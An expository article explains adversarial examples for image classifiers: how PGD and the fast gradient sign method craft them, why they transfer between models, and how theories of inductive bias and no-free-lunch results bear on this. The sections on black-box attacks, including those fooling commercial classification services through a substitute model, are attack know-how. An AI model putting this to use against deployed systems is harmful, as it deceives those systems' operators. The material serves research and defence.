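# Inductive bias in learning algorithms and why adversarial examples transfer between models

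## What adversarial examples are, and the discovery that they transfer

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has changed so slightly that its true class stays the same, but the model now misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described such inputs for image-recognition networks and named them. It also reported that an image altered to fool one network often fools another that was not used to make it. This second finding, called transfer, has proved harder to explain. Transfer lets attackers prepare an input on their own model and use it against a model they cannot inspect. It also suggests that separately trained models fail for some common reason. Some researchers look for that reason in the data, and others in inductive bias, meaning any basis, other than fit to the training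 data, on which a learner chooses one generalization over another.

### Classifiers, loss and the perturbation budget

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x consists of the brightness values of the pixels. Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, also ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, or 784 dimensions for MNIST. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the label changes.

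A neural network computes f using many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the network's output on x is when the right label is y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next batch of training images, many thousands of times.

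A "slight" change must also be defined numerically. A norm measures the size of a change to an image, and *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) lists the usual ones: L0 counts the altered pixels, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the most that the chosen norm may reach. An L∞ budget of 8/255 means that no pixel may change by more than eight of the 255 brightness steps. These norms only roughly approximate what people can see, and nobody has a good formula for that.

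### Making an adversarial example

An attack uses the machinery of training on a different variable. Training holds the images fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss; the attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of a model's resistance. Its update is

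xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original image x and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Keeping only the sign of each entry, the attacker moves each pixel by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Ten rounds of these steps may be enough, though some attacks run for hundreds.

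The sign rule comes from a linear approximation of the loss. If the gradient is g, a small change δ raises the loss by about δ·g. When no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest possible rise is about ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The attacker achieves it by moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient. The sum has 150,528 terms for a 224 by 224 colour image, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this single step of size ε as the fast gradient sign method. PGD takes many smaller steps because the gradient changes along the way.

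Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart but had nearly equal losses, so the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They also used PGD as a defence, in a method called adversarial training, which runs PGD on each training image and updates the model's parameters on the perturbed version. A model trained this way is called robustly trained.

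Even the best defended classifiers often fail. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench has an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For ImageNet, the figures are 78.80% and 62.12%, at a smaller budget of 4/255. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report a similar figure, 62.3%, for the strongest of four robustly trained ImageNet models.

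The update above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, so the attacker replaces y in the loss with that class and takes a step that decreases the loss. Only the label and the sign change in the formula, but the difference between the two attacks matters a great deal for transfer.

### The discovery

Before PGD, Szegedy and colleagues used a slower search. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest L2 change r that makes f(x + r) = l. They approximated this by minimizing a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss on l. For every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was close to the original and hard to spot. They wrote that it would have been natural to expect the exact perturbation to be an accident of one training run.

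To check, they trained six classifiers on MNIST: three linear ones, two networks with two hidden layers, and one built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input). They then tested the adversarial examples made on each classifier on the other five. Examples made on the smaller of the two networks fooled the larger 6.6% of the time, and examples made on the larger fooled the smaller 20.3% of the time. Random noise stronger than either set of perturbations caused no errors on these two networks. Some of the other figures need discounting because the classifiers also made errors on unaltered images. One linear classifier misread 21.1% of the examples made on the smaller network, but it already misread 21.2% of the unaltered images, so that figure shows no transfer.

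Szegedy and colleagues next varied the training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and a third network on the second. Transfer was modest when they used the smallest change that fooled the source model, the network on which they made the example. Examples from one first-half network fooled the other in 26.2% of cases and the second-half network in 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. Then they pushed each image further in the same direction, raising the average change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused under 3% errors.

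That jump is more informative than the first set of rates. The smallest successful change stops just past the source model's decision boundary, so a second model whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the example correctly. The networks seem to have shared the direction of weakness more than the exact position of the boundary. However, these were small networks classifying digits, and both halves of the data came from one collection.

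### Transfer between different kinds of learner

Transfer might be specific to neural networks, since they resemble one another. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested five kinds of learner on MNIST: a deep network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Logistic regression turns weighted sums of the pixels into probabilities, which gives flat boundaries between classes. The support vector machine also draws flat boundaries, but places them to leave the widest margin. The decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels. The nearest-neighbour classifier does no training and copies the label of the closest stored image.

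The team chose an attack to suit each type of model. The network and logistic regression have gradients, so the one-step sign method works on both. For nearest neighbours, the team attacked a smoothed version with a gradient. For the support vector machine, they moved the image in the direction opposite to the weights of the correct class. For the decision tree, they found a nearby branch ending in another class and changed the few pixels needed for the tree's tests to lead there.

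One experiment used five models of each kind, each trained on a separate set of 10,000 images. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions at rates above 94% and between deep networks at rates of 49% or more. They transferred less often between models of the other three kinds. In tests across kinds, the support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. The deep network had the lowest error rates, from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the model used to make the examples.

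These results show that transfer is not limited to neural networks, but the attacks were allowed to make large changes. Most of the sign-method attacks between different kinds of model moved pixels by up to 0.25 on the scale from black to white, eight times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues, unlike Szegedy and colleagues, gave no noise baseline, and a decision tree that tests whether one pixel is brighter than some threshold might change its output under almost any disturbance of that size. The examples made on the tree were changed only about a tenth as much on average as the others, so we can conclude little from their low transfer.

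The team also attacked digit classifiers it had trained through Amazon's and Google's commercial services, without access to the models' internals. For each service, the team had 800 images labeled, trained a logistic regression to imitate the labels, and used that imitation to make adversarial examples. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. According to Amazon's documentation, its method was also logistic regression, which makes the higher figure less surprising.

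Some perturbations also carry over from image to image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small change v that alters a network's answer on most images. Their procedure goes through a set of images, and whenever the current v fails on one, it adds the smallest extra change that takes that image across the boundary, then shrinks v back within a size limit. With an L∞ limit of 10 brightness steps, the v built for each of six ImageNet networks changed that network's answers on 78% to 94% of images not used to build it. When applied to another of the six networks, it changed 39% to 74% of the answers. The rates were highest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, so architecture has some influence. The same network can also have several very different universal perturbations, since five built for one network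 lay almost at right angles to one another.

### What a transfer rate depends on

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the source model that also fool the receiving model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) writes it as (1/|A|) · Σ 1[f(x_adv) ≠ y], where A is the set of examples, f is the receiving model, y is the correct label, and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Papernot and colleagues instead counted how often the receiving model's answer changed between the clean image and the adversarial one, which gives a different figure whenever that model makes mistakes on clean images.

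The choice of attack can matter more than any other factor. Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks under shared settings, most of them with 1,000 ImageNet images, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the source. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are both convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, while ViT is a transformer and processes the image as a series of patches. The table gives the percentage of examples that succeeded on each model.

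| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step, untargeted | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten sign steps, untargeted | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| DeCoWA, untargeted | 92.6 | 98.7 | 59.8 |
| DeCoWA, targeted | 100.0 | 20.7 | 7.2 |

The ten-step attack succeeds far more often than the one-step attack on the source model, but less often on both receiving models. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details that only ResNet-50 has. DeCoWA makes such details harder to exploit by computing its gradients on elastically warped copies of the image. With the same models and budget, its success rate on ViT is eight times that of the plain ten-step attack. A low transfer rate may therefore mean that two models have little in common, or only that the attack was poorly suited to transfer.

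DeCoWA loses most of its success when it targets a specific class, even though the targeted version ran for 300 steps. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported the same problem a decade earlier. Its targeted examples almost never kept the intended label on a second model until they were made on several source models at once. Targeted examples are harder to transfer because both models must make the same mistake, whereas an untargeted example transfers if both models go wrong in any way. With the best targeted attack on this ResNet-50, VGG-16 now predicts the intended label in 80.5% of cases and ViT does in 41.5%, which is hard to explain by general fragility.

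### The puzzle

Goodfellow and colleagues called the transfer of adversarial examples across architectures and training sets "the most intriguing fact" about them. Unrelated programs rarely share a bug, so this transfer suggests that the models have something in common. The candidates are the training data, the architecture and the training procedure.

Early experiments tested transfer between models that had less in common. Szegedy and colleagues trained models on two halves of MNIST that shared no images. Other experiments used logistic regression and a decision tree, which differ in structure and also in training, since a tree grows by picking one pixel threshold at a time. Adversarial examples transferred in both cases, though transfer was weaker between the models trained on separate halves of MNIST. In all of these studies, the source and receiving models learned the same task from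 the same collection of images, so the shared data could explain transfer. But a vast number of classifiers can agree on every example in a finite training set and disagree elsewhere, so an explanation must also account for why separate learners so often settle on classifiers that fail in the same places.

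## Why a learner without bias cannot generalize

Many classifiers fit any finite training set, so something besides the data must determine which one a learner returns. Tom Mitchell gave this the name now usually used, bias, in a 1980 Rutgers University technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than consistency with the training examples.

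Gordon and desJardins illustrate the idea with toy blocks. A learner has to work out which blocks are stable on a table from two examples, a small blue cube that is stable and a small red sphere that rolls off. If it prefers to describe blocks by size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it can use only shape, it concludes that cubes are stable. Both rules fit both examples, but they classify a small blue sphere differently.

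The learner that can use only shape has a restriction bias. It cannot express a rule about colour, so no amount of data could lead it to one. The learner that prefers size and colour has a preference bias. It could express the rule about shape, but it ranks other rules higher. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) takes both terms from Mitchell's later textbook. Logistic regression has a strong restriction bias because it can draw only flat boundaries. A large neural network can fit almost any labelling of its training images, so most of its bias has to lie in its preferences.

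"Bias" also has a statistical meaning: the gap between the average of an estimate over many random samples and the true value. Fitting straight lines to data involves a strong inductive bias, but if the true relation is a straight line, the fitted slope is right on average and has no statistical bias. Inductive bias is also different from prejudice against a group of people. A hiring model can learn prejudice from unfair past decisions, and a learner with a different inductive bias might learn the same prejudice from the same records.

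### Mitchell's counting argument

Mitchell asked what would happen to a learner with no bias. Suppose each input, or instance, is a list of binary features, and the learner must determine which instances belong to some concept. A hypothesis is a candidate for that concept and amounts to the set of instances it labels positive. The version space contains every hypothesis the learner can express that agrees with all the training examples. Each new example removes the hypotheses that mislabel it. The learner can classify an unseen instance with certainty only if all the remaining hypotheses give it the same label.

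A learner without a restriction must be able to express every possible concept, so its language is the power set of the instances, the collection of all their subsets. If a hypothesis fits the training data, changing only its label for an instance x outside that data gives another subset that fits equally well. The version space, which contains all the hypotheses that fit, therefore divides into pairs that differ only on x, and exactly half of its hypotheses label x positive. If the learner also has no preference among them, it has no basis for labeling x.

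More data does not help with this. When a learner has the labels of 31 out of 32 instances, two hypotheses still fit them, and they disagree about the last instance. Mitchell concluded that an unbiased learner can do no better than store its training examples and look them up.

One common restriction allows only conjunctions, rules that require some features to have particular values. With five binary features there are 3⁵ = 243 conjunctions, because a rule can require each feature to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it. The same features give 2⁵ = 32 instances, and each subset of these instances is a possible concept, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, concepts. Conjunctions cover about one in 18 million of them, and the restriction rules out the rest before the learner receives any data.

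Suppose there are three binary features, and so eight possible instances, and a learner has seen that 110 and 111 are positive and 010 is negative. Five instances remain unseen: 000, 001, 011, 100 and 101. Without bias, 2⁵ = 32 labelings fit the data, and for each unseen instance, 16 of them make it positive and 16 make it negative.

If the learner instead considers only conjunctions, its rule must ignore the third feature, because the two positive examples differ there. The rule must require the first feature to be 1, because no other requirement excludes 010 while keeping both positives. It may also require the second feature to be 1, so two hypotheses remain, "the first feature is 1" and "the first and second features are 1". Both label 000, 001 and 011 negative, so the three training examples settle those three further cases. The hypotheses disagree only on 100 and 101.

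The gain depends on the concept being a conjunction. The rule "the first two features are equal" also fits all three examples. If that is the true rule, 000 and 001 are positive, but the learner's two remaining hypotheses would label both negative.

### Hume and Goodman

David Hume raised this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that even after we have observed two things together many times, we have no reason to infer anything about cases we have not observed. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents his argument as a fork. Pure logic cannot show that the future will resemble the past, because supposing that it will not involves no contradiction. Experience cannot show it either, because citing the past success of such inferences already assumes that past success is a guide to the future. Mitchell's pairs of hypotheses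 are a small, exact example of the first half, about logic.

Hume left open what it means for the future to resemble the past. Nelson Goodman took this up in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We expect the first emerald examined after the date to be green if we project "green", but blue if we project "grue". The date in its definition does not show that "grue" is artificial, because we would also need a date to define "green" if we started from "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours.

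The same thing happens with binary features. The textbook section *Limitations* gives an example that replaces three features x, y and z with a, b and c. Feature a is 1 when an odd number of x, y and z are 1, b is 1 when x and y differ, and c is 1 when y and z differ. The two descriptions carry the same information, and each looks complicated in terms of the other. For instance, y is 1 exactly when an odd number of a, b and c are 1.

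Applying this recoding to the three training examples above changes the learned rule. The positive examples 110 and 111 become 001 and 100, and the negative example 010 becomes 111. The only conjunction of the new features that fits is "b is 0", which means that the first two original features are equal. The table compares the answers for the five unseen instances, written in the original features.

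| Unseen instance | No restriction | Conjunctions of x, y, z | Conjunctions of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 16 to 16 | negative | positive |
| 001 | 16 to 16 | negative | positive |
| 011 | 16 to 16 | negative | negative |
| 100 | 16 to 16 | 1 to 1 | negative |
| 101 | 16 to 16 | 1 to 1 | negative |

Both learners use the same data and are restricted to conjunctions, but they give opposite answers on 000 and 001. A preference for simple rules is therefore not well defined until someone chooses the vocabulary for writing the rules.

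Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a similar point with numbers in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function on the integers from 0 to 18 maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Most people would guess f(x) = x and predict 0 for 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder on division by 19, fits equally well and predicts 9. We can't justify the first guess by saying that it belongs to a small family, the 361 straight lines of this arithmetic, because the second function belongs to a family of the same size, the 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x². The cubic family seems contrived only to someone who already prefers straight lines.

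### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer formalized these worries as theorems. In the best-known version, all learners have the same accuracy on unseen inputs when we average over every possible target function.

The proof extends Mitchell's count, and Ebtekar and colleagues give a short version. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training set contains m of the inputs with their correct labels. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k labels, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with the training set. For each label, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions, or 1/k of them, assign that label to a given unseen input. Whatever the learner predicts there is therefore right for 1/k of the functions. The same holds for every unseen input and every training set, so it also holds on average. With two labels, every learner averages 50%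 on unseen inputs, the same as tossing a coin.

"Every learner" includes some odd ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules, including one that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so all the rules have the same average accuracy. Wolpert drew the same conclusion about cross-validation, a standard method that tries several learners on held-out data and keeps the best. Averaged over all possible targets, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst.

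Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem whose conclusion concerns a single task rather than an average over targets. Suppose a learner sorts inputs into two classes and trains on fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs. Then, for any such learner, there is a task that some function solves perfectly but on which the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

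The proof has four steps:

1. Choose 2m inputs, make them all equally likely, and consider every way of labelling them. The training set contains at most m different inputs, so at least half of the 2m are unseen.
2. Pick an unseen input and pair up the labelings that differ only there. Both members of a pair produce the same training set, so the learner returns the same classifier, which is wrong on that input for exactly one of the two.
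3. Averaged over all labelings, the error on unseen inputs is therefore 1/2. Since they make up at least half of the inputs, the average total error is at least 1/4. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, so on that labelling the learner's expected error is at least 1/4.
4. Let p be the probability that the error reaches 1/8. The expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, since an error can never exceed 1. This can be 1/4 or more only if p is at least 1/7.

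Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, published a computer-checked proof of this theorem.

The fractions 1/8 and 1/7 are small because the learner can train on almost half of all possible inputs. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is to show that if there are at least k times as many possible inputs as training examples, then some task gives an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). MNIST has 60,000 training images, while there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of that size with 256 brightness levels. Every learner would therefore perform practically at chance on some two-class labelling of those images.

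### What the averaging assumes

These theorems are correct, so the dispute is about their relevance. The averaging version gives every target function the same weight. Almost all of those functions assign labels with no pattern, and under equal weights the labels in the training set carry no information about any other label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount a 1995 objection by Rao and colleagues that this amounts to defining a random universe in which nobody can learn anything. Unsurprisingly, all learners do equally well there.

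Wolpert replied that anyone who rejects equal weights must justify some other weighting. He added that if we also average over the possible weightings, the algorithms tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the unsupported assumption one level up, since we can ask why all weightings should count equally. They think critics were wrong to look for the true distribution of learning problems, because Wolpert had not shown that one exists, let alone that it is uniform.

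Their objection does not affect the textbook theorem, which states that no fixed procedure for turning data into a classifier succeeds on every task that some other procedure could learn. The proof uses an average only to show that at least one task exists on which the procedure fails, so the conclusion does not depend on how likely that task is. The theorem is weaker than Wolpert's claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it is enough to show that every learner needs a bias. It does not imply that learning is hard in practice. As *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) points out, many important problems may contain structure that a learner can find in the training data, without a statistician supplying it in advance.

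### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question the theorems' picture of a learning algorithm as something that takes in data and returns a classifier. Many standard methods need a second input, a model, which here means the set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the classifier in a given set F that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The bias is in F, and the user has to state it. We can then ask whether the method makes good use of whatever F it receives.

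Learning theory can answer that question. Suppose that F is finite and that the n training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. Then the expected error of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most

√( ln|F| / 2n )

where |F| is the number of classifiers in F. The bound holds whatever the distribution is. The perverse method that picks the classifier with the most training errors has the mirror-image guarantee, and ends up close to the worst member of F. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that we do have grounds for preferring one method to the other, despite Wolpert's theorem.

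With 20 binary features, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, conjunctions. If F contains only these, the bound after 1,000 examples puts the learner's error rate within about 0.10 of the best conjunction's. If F instead contains every labeling of the 2²⁰ possible inputs, the bound is about 19, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

This reply justifies the method but not the choice of F. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) distinguishes model-relative from absolute justification: a method can work well relative to any suitable model, but no model works well in all circumstances. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this limit. Any earlier findings used to defend F rested on their own assumptions, which also need justification. They regard the remaining difficulty as Hume's general problem of induction, to which machine learning adds nothing.

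Neural networks raise a more practical difficulty, which Sterkenburg and colleagues also acknowledge. The reply works best when the method and the model are separate, and in deep learning they are hard to separate. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a well-known 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image collection with random ones, and standard networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly. The set of functions such a network can reach is therefore far too rich for bounds of this kind to explain why the same network does well on images with their real labels. Many functions in the set fit the real training data perfectly, and nobody wrote down the preference that selects among them.

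The guarantee also covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker's inputs are not drawn from that distribution, so a classifier can satisfy the bound and still fail on nearly every image the attacker alters.

### Compressible data and one bias for many tasks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real learning problems share a kind of structure, so one general bias can work for many of them. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. A very short program can output a million zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by 100 bits or more is below one in 10²⁹.

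Goldblum and colleagues used this fact to test whether real labels look random. If a classifier gives the correct label probability p, a suitable code can store that label in about −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, compared with 3.3 bits for one of ten equally likely classes. Decoding the labels requires the classifier, so the total must include the classifier's compressed size. They calculated this total for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and for small networks on tables of data from other fields. In most cases the total was well below the size of the uncompressed labels, so those labels are almost certainly not random.

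They then proved their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, then with high probability a classifier can have a loss much below that of guessing only if its description is long relative to the number of examples, which means it must store labels to beat guessing. The equal weighting in Wolpert's theorem puts nearly all the weight on data like this, which cannot be compressed.

For compressible data, a preference for short descriptions gives a guarantee. If K is the length in bits of a program for the classifier, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

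error on new data ≤ error on training data + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If a classifier can be described in 1,000 bits and is trained on 50,000 examples, then with 99% confidence its error on new data is at most about 0.08 above its training error. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if the function it has learned compresses well.

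Goldblum and colleagues tested how general this bias is by training small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, so sliding filters have no obvious use. The networks still predicted the labels well, and the compression bound accounted for most of their performance. Language models also favoured simple sequences, even before training, when their parameters were random.

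A learner with a general bias of this sort could also make some of the choices that engineers now make by hand. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, does better than a large vision transformer on the CIFAR datasets and worse on ImageNet. Goldblum and colleagues combined the two models' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, and the combination did well on both.

One objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, just as the simplicity of a conjunction depends on the features. Changing the language alters complexities by at most a constant. That constant matters little for very long strings, but real datasets are finite and the constant can be large. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a suitable language can produce any preference among strings of any fixed length.

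Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the explanation itself. In classical theory, choosing from a small set of hypotheses provably limits the gap between training error and error on new data, whatever the data distribution. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single hypothesis. Bounds like the one above are useful only if some classifier with a short description also fits the data, which depends on the data. Goldblum and colleagues would agree, since their experiments are meant to show that such classifiers exist. But their evidence that labels are compressible comes from networks that had already learned to predict those labels. This evidence rules out random labels but adds little to the fact that the networks succeeded.

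The choice of datasets matters too. People rarely assemble a table of airline delays unless they expect its columns to help predict delays. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that how people collect and organize data may partly explain why the data contain simple patterns. They also cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that the usual simplicity bias suits image classification but is a poor fit for some other tasks, including learning from tables. This is compatible with the airline and advertising results, because a network can do far better than chance on a table even if another kind of learner does better still.

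Past success cannot provide the missing justification either. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the counting proof to whole sequences of learning problems. After any number of solved problems, the next target function could still be anything, and each possibility is consistent with the same number of continuations. They apply this to evolution, which might seem to acquire good biases from nothing. If each creature in an infinite population computes a random function and survives a day only by answering that day's input correctly, those that survive three days still do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if the original population already favoured some functions over others.

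They propose Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. They measure a program's length given all the information the learner already has, so a program can call on existing software or data with a short command. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code already contains extra information about the data. No computer can carry out the method exactly. The guarantee is also only relative to other available predictors, and in a random world all of them would fail, including Solomonoff induction.

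Goldblum and colleagues argue that successful learners have similar biases, and this is the claim in their argument that matters most for transfer. Two learners that chose at random among all the two-class labelings that fit their training data would agree on only half of the unseen inputs. Two learners biased toward compressible functions should agree much more often, and some of that agreement could be on wrong answers. However, the compression results concern ordinary test data, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a task that a learner cannot learn from an adversarial input on which a trained model fails. Many different functions are compressible, and two of them can agree on nearly every natural photograph but have different decision boundaries close to those photographs, where an attacker searches.

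## Where the biases of neural networks come from

The random-label experiment comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The researchers trained each network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the real labels and once with random ones. They used no explicit regularization (measures meant to discourage memorizing, such as a penalty on large weights). The table gives accuracy in percent.

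| Network | Parameters | Real labels, training | Real labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" reports that, with the same training settings, networks took only modestly longer to train on random labels than on real ones. Explicit regularization doesn't explain the good test scores on real labels, since Inception reached 85.75% without it and 89.05% with it, while guessing scores 10%.

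Even a relatively small network can memorize its training labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n inputs of d dimensions. The network uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line, n thresholds to separate the projected points, and n output weights to assign the labels. Each threshold switches on one more hidden unit just before the next point on the line, so that unit's output weight can set the point's label without changing the earlier ones. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 3,072 pixel values each, this comes to 103,072 weights.

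Some of the bias must come from architecture. In the table, Inception and the fully connected network are about the same size and both fit the real training labels perfectly, but their test scores differ by 33 points.

### Convolution, attention and soft biases

In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with two constraints. Locality removes all the weights except those linking an output to a small patch of the image, and weight sharing makes the remaining weights the same at every position. Six 3 by 3 filters on an MNIST image have 54 weights, while a fully connected layer with the same 4,704 outputs would need about 3.7 million. Weight sharing also makes the layer translation equivariant, so if the image shifts, the output shifts with it. A filter that learns to detect an edge in one corner therefore detects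 it everywhere.

A vision transformer has weaker constraints than a convolutional network. Its attention layers update each patch of the image with an average over all the patches, using weights computed from their contents. Opposite corners can interact in the first layer, whereas small convolutional filters need many layers to connect them. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists attention's bias as equivariance over permutations, which means that shuffling the patches only shuffles the outputs. Designers therefore add a code for each patch's position, and the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. It still applies the same learned weights to every patch, which is one of the two constraints of convolution.

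Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that hard constraints are unnecessary. A soft bias prefers some solutions without forbidding others, like the preference biases in Mitchell's scheme. Wilson's main example fits a polynomial f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ by minimizing

data misfit + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on an equal coefficient of x. The polynomial will therefore fit a straight line to data that lie on one, but it can still bend if the data require it. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty matched or outperformed both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one at every dataset size. A 150th-order version fitted structured data sensibly and could also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson concludes that Zhang and colleagues' results are not peculiar to neural networks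 and need no new theory.

Wilson also cites evidence that networks with a soft preference for a symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did better when the data was only approximately symmetric. After training, vision transformers can even be more translation equivariant than convolutional networks, because downsampling in convolutional networks partly breaks their equivariance.

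The polynomial shows that a very flexible model can generalize, but it favors low orders because Wilson added a penalty to the loss, and Inception had no such penalty.

### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

Some of a neural network's bias comes from the training procedure. Gradient descent tends to reach certain solutions even when the loss doesn't favour them over others that fit the data equally well. This tendency is called its implicit bias. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked it out exactly for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

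Suppose a flat boundary through the origin can separate two classes. Reversing the sign of every input in the negative class simplifies the notation, because a weight vector w is then right about example xₙ whenever w·xₙ > 0. Take the loss to be Σ exp(−w·xₙ); the usual logistic loss behaves the same way once w is large. Lengthening a w that classifies everything correctly always lowers this loss, so w grows forever and only its direction can settle. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps

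w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), where ŵ minimizes ‖w‖² subject to w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n

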